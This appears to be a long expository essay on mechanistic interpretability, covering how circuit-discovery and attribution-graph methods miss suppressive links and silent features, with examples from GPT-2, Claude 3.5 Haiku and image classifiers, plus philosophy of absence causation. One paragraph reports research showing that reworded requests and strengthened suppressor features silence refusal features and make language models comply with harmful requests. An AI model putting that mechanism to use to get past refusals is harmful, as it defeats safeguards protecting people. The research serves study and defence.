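Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using tokens grouped by how common they were. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A suppressor's absence from one discovered circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

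Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that many evaluations are too lenient. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, instead of only those the search selected. Keeping the extra connections raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Under this lenient test, a circuit's score could benefit from a suppressing connection that its diagram omits.

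Even when size and procedure are fixed, the wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits and describes cases where the more faithful one does worse on a separate test of behaviour. The paper attributes this to the ablation, which changes the inputs to the remaining components. For example, a copy-suppressing head will behave differently in a circuit that lacks the heads it normally responds to.

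### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit for completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K a set of heads from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every possible set K of heads removed from both the circuit and the model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested only a sample, which included random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Mover Heads. The circuit passed both tests. The simpler circuit without negative or backup heads did not, because the model kept working much better than this circuit when both lost the same heads.

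Wang and colleagues then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time to K. Their own circuit also failed this test, with a score of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. The simpler circuit did about as badly. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, so they revealed little about what the circuit was missing. Three of the four sets that Wang and colleagues list include negative head 10.7.

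The completeness test can also miss negative components. In the example with effects of +2, +3 and −3, the circuit containing only the +2 head passes. Removing that head leaves a total effect of 0 in both the circuit and the full model, where the +3 and −3 heads cancel. When effects are additive, the incompleteness score always equals the absolute value of the omitted heads' total effect, whichever heads K contains, so the test adds no information beyond the faithfulness score.

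The test is more useful when components respond to one another. Suppose a circuit consists of one head that adds 3. The model also has a suppressor that subtracts half of whatever this head adds, and an independent head that adds 1.5. The circuit and the model both score 3. But if the researcher removes the first head from both, the suppressor has nothing to subtract, so the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 1.5. This difference shows that the circuit is missing components.

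To pass the minimality test, each head v has to make a large difference once some set K of the circuit's other heads is gone:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The test uses the absolute value of the change in logit difference, so a rise counts as much as a fall and negative heads can pass. With 11.10 already removed, removing 10.7 changes the logit difference by 0.94. Wang and colleagues report a change of at most 0.36 for any Name Mover Head. By this test, the heads that work against the right answer are more clearly part of the circuit than the heads that copy it, although the comparison is rough because K, the set of heads already removed, differs from head to head.

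Mueller and colleagues left completeness out of the benchmark's scores for ordinary language models because it is impractical to compute without knowing the true circuit. Instead, they trained a small network to do the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified, and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the version of EAP-IG that varies internal activations scored 0.81, and the version with the best average on the main benchmark scored 0.71. Exact edge patching scored only 0.28, although it had the best CPR and CMD on GPT-2 small's version of the task.

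## Finding the silent features and absent concepts that matter

Researchers can test whether a silent component matters by activating it, but first they have to know which one to activate. A large dictionary of learned features contains millions of candidates, nearly all of them silent on any one input. The usual tools for finding candidates don't help much. Attribution graphs, which trace how a language model's features influence one another, show only active features, and the standard methods for explaining image classifiers show only what is in the image.

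### From features to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. They first train a transcoder, a second network that predicts the output of a model's MLP layers from their input. The training penalises activity, so only a few of the transcoder's features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at each token.

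The transcoder is an imperfect copy. When it replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To describe a single prompt exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. They also fix the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation at the values they have on that prompt. One feature's direct effect on another is then a simple product:

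A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the paths from its output to the target feature t. Activity is never negative, so the link has the same sign as the weight. Apart from constants, the target's total input is the sum of the links into it, and the target is active if this total exceeds a threshold.

A full graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with little influence on the predicted token. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The graph can still show suppression as long as the target stays active. For example, a feature that receives +3 from one source and −2 from another is still active, so the graph can show both links.

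### Why silent features drop out

If a source feature is silent, a(s) is 0, so every link out of it is also 0, whatever the weights, and the feature has no influence on the predicted token within the graph. By default, the graph doesn't include silent features as targets either, so the links that silenced them are also missing.

Consider again the small network in which A suppresses B, and B suppresses C:

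b = ReLU(1 − a), c = ReLU(x − 2b)

When a and x are both 1, C is active and B is silent. A graph that traces C's activity contains only one link, from x, because B contributes nothing and A affects C only through B. The graph correctly describes where C's activity came from, but it omits that C would have been silent without A.

A researcher who asks about B can easily recover the missing information. B's total input consists of a constant +1 and −1 from A, and the same method can calculate both. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies attribution graphs to models that generate images. It traces a feature's total input instead of its activity because the total input can be negative, so it still carries information when the feature is silent. But a researcher has to choose the target in advance. Mazur and colleagues found theirs by browsing features and comparing prompts. They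 inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. Each graph can take about 40 minutes on a high-end processor.

### Familiar names and "can't answer" features

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of silent features helps explain why the model sometimes makes things up. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it cannot find a record of such a person. "Can't answer" features promote the apology. They receive positive input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input. Other features promote naming a sport, but the model still apologises.

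If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the model answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate features that represent familiar people and questions with known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, which become inactive or much weaker. This is double prevention, because the known-answer features stop the "can't answer" features from preventing the model from naming a sport.

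Researchers at Anthropic tested this account by intervening on the features. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

The same circuit can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Weakening the known-answer features enough made the model decline to answer. The active features that favour this title could explain why the model chose it over another, since it is a plausible guess for someone in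 that field. But explaining why the model guessed at all also requires explaining why the "can't answer" features did not stop it.

The experiments support the circuit but suggest it is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

### Paired prompts

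Ameisen and colleagues identified the relevant silent features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an unfamiliar name, and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. A feature that is active for the unfamiliar Batkin and silent for the familiar Jordan is a good candidate for something the model suppresses when it recognises Jordan. The researcher can then add this feature to the graph for the Jordan prompt as a target and trace its inputs. For example, if it receives +3 from the features for conversations and −5 from the known-answer features, its total input is −2, and it is silent because of the negative link.

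Like activation patching, comparing a pair of prompts can reveal only what differs between them. If the researchers had compared Michael Jordan with Serena Williams, the "can't answer" features would probably have been silent on both prompts, and the comparison would have produced features for basketball and tennis instead. They had to suspect that the model treats familiar and unfamiliar names differently before they could choose Batkin.

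The same names can help researchers study different things in another model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of smaller models. An online post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, uses this software with the prompts "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Google's Gemma 2 2B gives "basketball" a probability of 72.8% after the first prompt, and its most likely continuation of the second is "golf", at 12.1%. This pair may help researchers find features for recognising names, but the model guesses in both cases, so they can't use the pair to study how it suppresses an apology.

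### One ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues also propose a search that would not require a second prompt. A researcher would ablate active features and look for silent ones that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the small network, B is one such feature, because removing A activates it. On the Jordan prompt, removing a known-answer feature might activate a "can't answer" feature.

Ablating features one at a time is manageable, since a prompt of 20 tokens with a hundred active features at each token requires about 2,000 ablations. But single ablations can miss a feature that has two suppressors, if either is enough to keep it silent. Suppose the feature's total input is 3 − 4 − 4 = −5. Removing one suppressor raises the total only to −1, so the feature stays silent, while removing both raises it to 3. Testing every pair among 2,000 features would take about two million ablations.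 This problem could well arise on the Jordan prompt, since features for familiar people and features for known answers both suppress the "can't answer" group.

The search would also pick up features that have no effect on the answer, since removing one feature may activate others that don't matter to it. A researcher would need a further experiment to determine which of the newly active features matter.

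*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in individual cells. The experiment removed 120 features one at a time and found 52,116 consistent effects on later features. The later feature became less active in about 80% of these cases. It became more active in the other 20%, which the paper interprets as release from suppression. The paper calls a link "inhibitory" when removing the source lowers the target, but such a link would usually be called excitatory. The links usually called inhibitory are the other 20%. The count includes any sufficiently consistent rise in activity, so it doesn't show how many of the released features had been completely silent.

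A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), removed each of 4,065 features in one layer and found 1,393,850 effects on features in three later layers, or about 343 per removed feature. A search without a hypothesis produces many more links than anyone could inspect by hand, even in a dictionary far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

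### Features that are never active together

Studying the weights between features directly also avoids depending on a particular prompt. Many of these weights are only interference between overlapping features. A researcher could filter these out by keeping only the weights between features that are often active together, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would discard important inhibitory weights.

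The filter is most likely to discard the most effective inhibition. Suppose that in 10,000 prompts, a known-answer feature is active in 2,000 and a "can't answer" feature in 1,000. If they were independent, both would be active in about 200. But if the first always silences the second, they are never active together, and the filter drops the link however large its weight. It may keep a weaker inhibitory link that only lowers its target's activity from 3 to 1.

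One could instead look for pairs of features that occur together less often than expected by chance. That would pick out the pair in this example, but also a feature for cricket and one for organic chemistry, which rarely occur together because few texts discuss both. Requiring a negative weight between the two features would shorten the list, but interference can also produce negative weights, so the researcher would still need an ablation to confirm that one feature silences the other.

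### Suppression through attention

The original attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they also miss suppression that works by changing where a head attends. In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, such a graph could show that the Name Mover Heads copied "Mary", but not that the S-Inhibition Heads had directed their attention away from "John".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address part of this problem. Before the softmax, a head's score for a position depends on the residual stream at two places, the position that is attending and the position it might read from. Each stream is approximately a sum of features, so the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

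score = Σ q(i) × k(j) × M(i, j)

Here q(i) is the activity of feature i at the attending position, k(j) is the activity of feature j at the other position, and M(i, j) depends on the head's weights. The full formula also has terms for biases and errors. A pair of features with a negative M lowers the score, making the head less likely to attend to that position.

Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads", which help the model answer yes, and "discordance heads", which help it answer no. Features for "yellow" and "banana" together raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to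 help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Silent features are missing here, as they are in the original graphs, because any pair that contains one contributes zero. With a softmax, a head may also attend to one position because something lowered the scores of the others, so an explanation may have to cover positions that the head ignored. Kamath and colleagues can calculate negative contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to identify the important ones, so they have to inspect them by hand.

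*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparser, which leaves less to inspect. A graph then needs 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the graph describes the retrained model, which may not suppress the same things as the original.

### Scoring silent features

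In several laboratories' joint review of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors list finding important suppressive links as an open problem. They note that attribution graphs explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave another way.

More recently, Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, proposed a score for ranking features that other features suppress. They distinguish a feature that the input does not drive from one that it does drive but that other features hold below its threshold. Their score multiplies three quantities:

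score = drive × suppression × effect on behaviour

Drive measures how closely the residual stream matches what the feature responds to. Suppression is the total strength of the negative links from active features. The effect on behaviour is the proportion of prompts, among those where the feature is active, on which ablating it changes what the model does.

Swain and Dutta tested the score on features that help five language models refuse harmful requests. When a reworded request led a model to comply, the highest-scoring features were suppressed two to four times as strongly and were up to 80% less active. They also strengthened the suppressors without changing the prompt, which lowered the features' activity and made the model more likely to comply. This is better evidence that the suppression itself matters.

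The score measures drive from a residual stream that already contains the suppressors' output, so a feature that receives +3 from excitation and −5 from suppression tends to have a negative drive, even though the input excites it strongly. This makes the score better suited to features just below their threshold than to heavily suppressed ones. Swain and Dutta also measure drive and suppression relative to the average candidate. A feature two standard deviations below average on both gets the same score as one two standard deviations above average on both, if their effects on behaviour are equal, because the product of two negatives is positive.

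Swain and Dutta also use a comparison to select candidates from hundreds of thousands of features. They look for features that are more active on refused harmful requests than on harmless ones, so a feature that is silent on both never becomes a candidate. They can then study the candidates on prompts where those features are silent.

### Concepts missing from an image

Standard explanations of image classifiers similarly miss concepts that are absent from the image. Hesse and colleagues define a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged input lowers the neuron's activation. The two most common kinds of explanation are poorly suited to finding such neurons. Attribution methods score each pixel by how much it raised or lowered an output, and an absent concept has no pixels to score. Feature visualisation looks for the inputs that activate a neuron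 most strongly, and these inputs lack the concept that suppresses it.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny network based on the motion detector in the fruit fly's visual system, with weights they set by hand. The first layer detects movement to the right and to the left. One output subtracts leftward from rightward movement, and the other averages the two. The standard methods explain the averaging output correctly. For the subtracting output, they highlight only rightward movement, although leftward movement inhibits that output by design.

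Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first, which they call non-target attribution, is to explain an output using images of other classes. For example, to see what counts against "Irish setter", a researcher would calculate how each part of a picture of a Sussex spaniel affects the "Irish setter" score. If the spaniel's snout has a strongly negative effect, the classifier may be using the absence of such a snout as evidence for a setter. The second is to search for inputs that minimise a neuron's activation instead of maximising it. The search has to use the value before the activation function, since a ReLU hides how strongly a neuron is inhibited. Both changes reveal that leftward movement inhibits the motion detector.

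The methods also worked on a small network trained to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel among several red and blue ones. Its "no green pixel" output had a positive connection from a detector of the other colours and a negative one from a detector of green. Standard attribution highlighted the red and blue pixels, which were equally common in both classes. Non-target attribution identified the green pixel as what lowered the output.

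### What happens when the missing concept appears

To test larger models, Hesse and colleagues used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a small patch from another image into a random corner and measured the activation again. These are the averages:

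| Model | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the channel most | Patch that activates the channel least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen to minimise the activation lowered it to 0.94. The random patches control for the effect of covering part of the image and adding an unnatural edge, so the much larger drop with the chosen patches is good evidence that their content inhibits the channels.

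Hesse and colleagues also compared their patches with an earlier method that describes neurons using logical expressions such as "water and not blue". Patches showing the negated concept lowered activation barely more than random patches did. The earlier method finds concepts that do not overlap with a neuron's activity, but a concept can fail to overlap without inhibiting the neuron.

The inhibition was widespread. Compared with random patches, the least activating ones had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in the last layer of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. A statistically significant effect can still be small, though, and the drop was smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50. Part of the drop in VGG19 may also not affect later layers, because the averages include negative values, which a ReLU would turn into zeros.

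In a further experiment on ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel for each correctly classified image and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. The prediction changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch from a monkey picture can both suppress a dog channel and provide evidence for a monkey. When the researchers allowed activations to fall but not to rise, the prediction changed only 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore affects predictions, but much less often than the 84% figure suggests.

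Many of the important channels in ResNet-50 seemed to respond to features of one class while encoding the absence of features from a similar class. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed, inhibited one channel that helps recognise border collies. This fits the idea that absences are most useful for telling similar things apart. The evidence is less systematic than the patch test, because the researchers selected three of the eight patches for each illustration by hand. The full sets of eight show that some channels encode the absence of several concepts.

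### A classifier that relied on missing patches

Ignoring absences can leave a model biased even after researchers try to correct it. In a public collection of skin images, many photographs of benign lesions contain colourful patches. A classifier can learn to treat the patches as a sign that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and none to the malignant ones.

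The usual correction adds a penalty during training whenever the pixels of the patch affect the score for "benign". But the classifier can still treat a missing patch as evidence that a lesion is malignant. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised any effect of the patch on the score for "malignant". They tested the resulting models on images with patches on the benign lesions, on neither kind, or on the malignant lesions only:

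| Correction during training | Patches on benign | No patches | Patches on malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Correcting for absence as well as presence raised accuracy on the bias-reversed images from 0.41 to 0.59. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the two kinds of lesion were equally common. Without patches, accuracy was 0.81, the same as for a model that had never seen the bias. But the patch still had a large effect on the corrected model, which recognised only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one. These results suggest that some of the bias remained, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method successfully removed it.

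Accuracy on the reversed images improved by a similar amount, from 0.46 to 0.64, when only half of the training images had the bias. It improved less with a vision transformer, from 0.56 to 0.60.

Some of the method's limits come from the definition, because nobody can remove a snout from a photograph without putting something else in its place, and the replacement may also affect the neuron. Negative attributions can also be noise. Hesse and colleagues checked for this in their smaller experiments by adding the supposedly missing concept to images, and the negative attributions became stronger, as expected. They suggest extending non-target attribution to language models, but their experiments cover only image classification.

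### The cost of a comparison

Paired prompts and non-target attribution require a comparison input on which the silent feature is active or the missing concept is present. Minimising a neuron's activation also requires such an input, but the search for the minimum supplies it. That search can only find concepts that occur in the images it covers, and someone still has to interpret the results.

Computing time depends on how many comparisons a researcher makes. In the skin-lesion experiment, which had two classes, non-target attribution roughly doubled it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so explaining every class's score would take 1,000 attributions per image instead of one. To save time, Hesse and colleagues first found the images that minimised each channel, then calculated attributions only for those. The average negative attribution was 178 on these images and 112 on random ones, so the shortcut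 does find stronger inhibition. But because the figure is also high for random images, a negative attribution by itself is weak evidence of a meaningful absence.

The greater drawback for exploratory work is that researchers need some idea of what they are looking for. The skin-lesion correction worked as well as it did because the researchers already knew about the patches and had marked where they were. Ameisen and colleagues regard exploring a model without a hypothesis as one of the main benefits of attribution graphs, and adding silent features by hand gives up some of that benefit. Researchers cannot add every silent feature, because almost all features are silent on any given prompt and most of them do not help explain what the model does.

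How much a comparison helps depends on whether the researcher can think of a relevant alternative. When a model invents the title of a paper, the obvious alternative is the answer "I don't know," and asking about an unfamiliar name is a natural way to produce it. When a model uses an odd word in the middle of a long answer, there may be dozens of alternatives, each requiring a different comparison, and the researcher may have no reason to try the one that would activate the relevant feature.

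## Describing inhibition without treating absences as things

When researchers find that an output depends on a silent component and write that "y's absence made z fire", they seem to add an absence to the list of the network's parts, which is what defenders of the production argument object to. Other descriptions avoid this, but each leaves something out.

### Four ways to write "x and not y"

The gate z = ReLU(x − 2y) is active only when x is present and y is absent. Researchers could describe it in at least four ways:

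| Description | What it commits one to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A negative edge from y to z | Two existing components and a dependence with a sign | That y matters only when x is present |
| An equation, z = x and not y, in which "absent" is the value 0 | Variables with a range of values, and what z would be for each combination | How the network carries out the dependence |
| A contrast: z fired rather than not, because y was off rather than on | A second case, real or imagined, in which y is on | What x contributes |
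| A NOT in a simpler model that matches the network | A translation from the network's activations into the simpler model's values | Degrees of activity, and every component the translation ignores |

The negative edge joins two components that exist whether or not y is active, so it mentions no absence. But it gives little information about how y and z are related. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) tells several stories about poisoned coffee that share the same graph. In one, an assassin poisons the coffee, a bodyguard withholds the antidote, and the victim dies. In another, the bodyguard adds a weak antidote that makes the death painless but does not prevent it. Both graphs have one arrow from the assassin's action to the victim's fate and another from the bodyguard's. A minus sign on the bodyguard's arrow would suit the first story, because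 the antidote prevents death. In the second, the sign would depend on whether we assign a painless death a higher or lower number than a painful one.

### Absence as a value of a variable

Hitchcock writes the first story as D = A and not B, where A is 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B is 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and D is 1 if the victim dies. This is the same function as the gate, with different variable names. The bodyguard's inaction is B = 0, one of the variable's two values rather than an extra item in the story. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly describe a causal mechanism as a function that turns some of a model's variables into others. Such a function takes a value for y on every input, and 0 is as valid a value as 1.

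The value 0 can stand for an ongoing process rather than an absence. In another of Hitchcock's stories, B is 0 when the victim's digestion is working normally and carries the poison into the blood. The equation is again D = A and not B, so a reader has to know what the values mean before deciding whether an equation involves an absence.

Using a variable also leaves open whether the bodyguard's inaction caused the death. Hitchcock distinguishes default values, which one would expect if nothing intervened, from deviant ones. A chain of dependence is self-contained if each later variable takes its default value whenever the earlier ones do. Suppose silence is the default for every component in the gate, x is 1 and y is 0. The chain from x to z is self-contained, because z would be silent if x were, but the chain from y to z is not, because y has its default value and z is active anyway. Hitchcock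 calls the second kind of dependence parasitic, since y's silence matters only because x is already driving z. He does not say whether parasitic dependence is real causation.

The choice of default can change the result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, known-answer features turn off the "can't answer" features, which lets the model name a sport. If we take inactivity as the default for the "can't answer" features, the chain from the known-answer features to the sport is not self-contained, because the "can't answer" features would be active when the known-answer features were inactive. If we take activity as the default for the "can't answer" features, the chain is self-contained, and under Hitchcock's theory the known-answer features are a cause of the answer in the full sense.

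Either state can be defended as the default for the "can't answer" features, which are presumably inactive on most text but seem to be active by default in conversations with an assistant. Hitchcock accepts that defaults can depend on the level of analysis. We ordinarily assume that people stay alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist might regard death as the default because staying alive takes so much work. Researchers can agree on the equations without agreeing on defaults, because the equations are the same either way.

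### A contrast between two cases

According to *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012), a causal explanation connects two differences. One is the difference to be explained, such as z firing in one case but not in another. The other is a difference in what led to those outcomes, such as y being off in the first case and on in the second. Something missing from either case can make this second difference.

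We can remove the absence by reversing the question. If z fired on the first input because y was off, we can ask instead why z stayed silent on the second, and answer that y was on. Since we can ask about any contrast in either direction, Lavelle and colleagues conclude that potentially half of all causal explanations involve an absence or omission. This makes absences seem much less mysterious.

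Some contrasts compare two actual cases, as when two people eat the same meal and only one gets food poisoning. Others compare an actual case with a possible one, as when someone asks why a plant died rather than survived. Paired prompts provide the first kind of contrast and ablation provides the second, with the advantage that a researcher can run the alternative instead of imagining it.

Lavelle and colleagues also describe how to refute an explanation that cites an absence. The explanation fails if supplying what was missing, with everything else kept the same, does not produce the other outcome. For example, a housekeeper accused of killing a plant by not watering it could reply that the plant had a fatal fungus and would have died anyway. Activation patching applies this test to the gate by copying y's value from the run on the second input into the run on the first.

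However, the test can give different results in the two directions. Suppose the gate has a second suppressor, w, so that z = ReLU(x − 2y − 2w). In the first run, only x is on, so z fires. In the second, x, y and w are all on, and z is silent. Turning y on in the first run silences z, which supports the claim that z fired because y was off. But when y is turned off in the second run, z stays silent because w is still on. This refutes the claim that z was silent because y was on. Lavelle and colleagues require that an absence explain the contrast in both directions. By that standard, y's silence alone does not explain z's firing, but the silence of y and w together does.

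A contrast can also combine a presence with an absence. Hesse and colleagues point out that many explanations of image classifiers swap part of one image for part of another. Replacing an Irish setter's snout with a spaniel's removes one concept and adds another. If the "Irish setter" score falls, the classifier may have been relying on the presence of the setter's snout, the absence of the spaniel's, or both.

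### A NOT in a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply it to neural networks. To claim that a network computes "x and not y", a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Write the simple model, with variables X, Y and Z and the rule Z = X and not Y.
2. Assign a separate group of the network's components to each variable and ignore the rest.
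3. Translate each group's activations into values of its variable, such as "present" and "absent".
4. Run the network on one input, but give one group the activations it has on another input. Make the corresponding change in the simple model and compare the outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such changes for which the outputs agree. When x and y can only be 0 or 1, the gate matches the rule every time.

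The match is less exact when activations can take intermediate values. Suppose the translation counts anything below 0.5 as absent. If x is 1, this works for y, because z is active whenever y is below 0.5. But if x is 0.6 and y is 0.4, the simple model counts x as present and y as absent, so it predicts that z is active. In fact the gate's total input is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so z is silent. A component counted as absent in a matched model can therefore be weakly active, and the NOT may be only approximately right.

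One of Geiger and colleagues' own examples shows how easily a NOT can fail. A small network takes two positive numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

The output is half their sum. For a = 5 and b = 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network by leaving out h₃, merging h₁ and h₂ into a single variable s, and keeping only two values for s. If a is at least as large as b, s is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The output is then

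s × a + (1 − s) × b

The term 1 − s means "not s". In the network, s is 1 exactly when h₂ is silent, so s = 1 corresponds to a silent neuron even though it looks like the presence of something in the simple model.

Geiger and colleagues present the simple model as an abstraction of the network. The two agree on every ordinary input, so a researcher who checked only those inputs would accept the NOT. But the two models can disagree when a researcher intervenes. Suppose a is 3 and b is 5, and the researcher replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values for a = 5 and b = 1, which are 4 and 0. The network then outputs (4 + 0 + 8)/2 = 6. The simple model, with s changed to 1, outputs a, which is 3. The outputs differ because s records only which number is larger, while the network's output also depends on the size of the difference.

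Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network contains a NOT rather than an AND, because a researcher could define a variable N that is 1 when y is silent and write Z = X and N. To keep track of inhibition, the researcher therefore has to say which value stands for activity.

A more serious limitation is that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In their experiments, they reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object task with language models whose weights were still random. They also matched the task's algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task. In these cases the translation performs the computation that the algorithm is supposed to describe. A matched NOT is therefore evidence about a network only if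 the translation is restricted, usually to linear functions.

Researchers disagree about whether the linear restriction is right. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports suggestions from neuroscience that linear maps are too permissive and others that they are too strict. Small networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations, but the paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, which gives the restriction some practical support. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so its complexity may indicate how well an algorithm fits.

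### Whether a silent neuron is a missing part

All four descriptions are compatible with a simple argument that silence is not an absence in the sense that worries philosophers:

1. A silent neuron exists throughout the run. Its weights are in the network, and the network computes its activation, which is zero.
2. Zero is one of the values the activation can have, so the neuron's silence is a state of a real part.
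3. A mechanistic explanation can cite the states of its parts.
4. Therefore an explanation can cite the neuron's silence without treating an absence as a part.

The argument's conclusion concerns only what an explanation may mention. A defender of production can therefore accept all four steps and still deny that y's silence produces z's activity. The same approach works for one of Mebius's examples of an absence, the missing magnesium ion in a nerve cell's channel. The channel is present throughout, and one can describe it as open instead of saying that magnesium is absent.

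The first premise is not true of every network. A mixture-of-experts model selects a few blocks of neurons for each token and does not run the others. The neurons in an unselected block have weights but no activation for that token, not even zero. Their inactivity is still a fact about something that exists, but a researcher would describe it more accurately as a result of the selection than as an activation of zero.

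Learned features raise a harder problem, because they exist only relative to a dictionary. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two variables, x₁ and x₂, are rotated by 20 degrees to produce two new ones. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the new variables are about 0.94 and −0.34, so both are active even though one of the original variables is silent. The two descriptions contain the same information, so whether there is a silent part depends on the choice of axes. With a transcoder, the silent unit also belongs to a second network that researchers trained to imitate the original.

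This objection applies equally to active features, since a different dictionary would also divide the activity differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard features as unseen entities that researchers must posit and discover, like subatomic particles. If they are right, a feature's silence is a state of something real as long as the dictionary has found a real feature; otherwise the silent feature is a fiction.

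Researchers could compare dictionaries by their modularity. In Woodward's sense, modularity is the extent to which one can disrupt some causal relationships in a system without disturbing others. It is a property of descriptions of a system, not of the system itself, so a description of the brain in terms of emotion and judgement might be less modular than one in terms of neurons. Researchers could prefer dictionaries whose features they can alter without changing how the other features interact. This would not guarantee a single best dictionary, but it would make the choice depend partly on experiments.

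The argument about silent neurons does not cover concepts that are missing from the input. If the network has a snout detector, the detector's silence is a state of part of the network. But Hesse and colleagues define a concept as a family of input patterns with a common effect on a neuron, so their definition of encoded absence does not require another part of the network, such as a detector, to represent the concept.

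In this case the missing concept is a feature of the input. A photograph without a snout is still a complete grid of pixels, and "has no snout" is a true description of that grid. The absence of a single word is even easier to locate, because the list that represents the input at each position has a 0 for that word. An equation or a contrast can therefore mention a missing concept without adding a part to the network, but a negative edge between two components can do so only if some component detects the concept.

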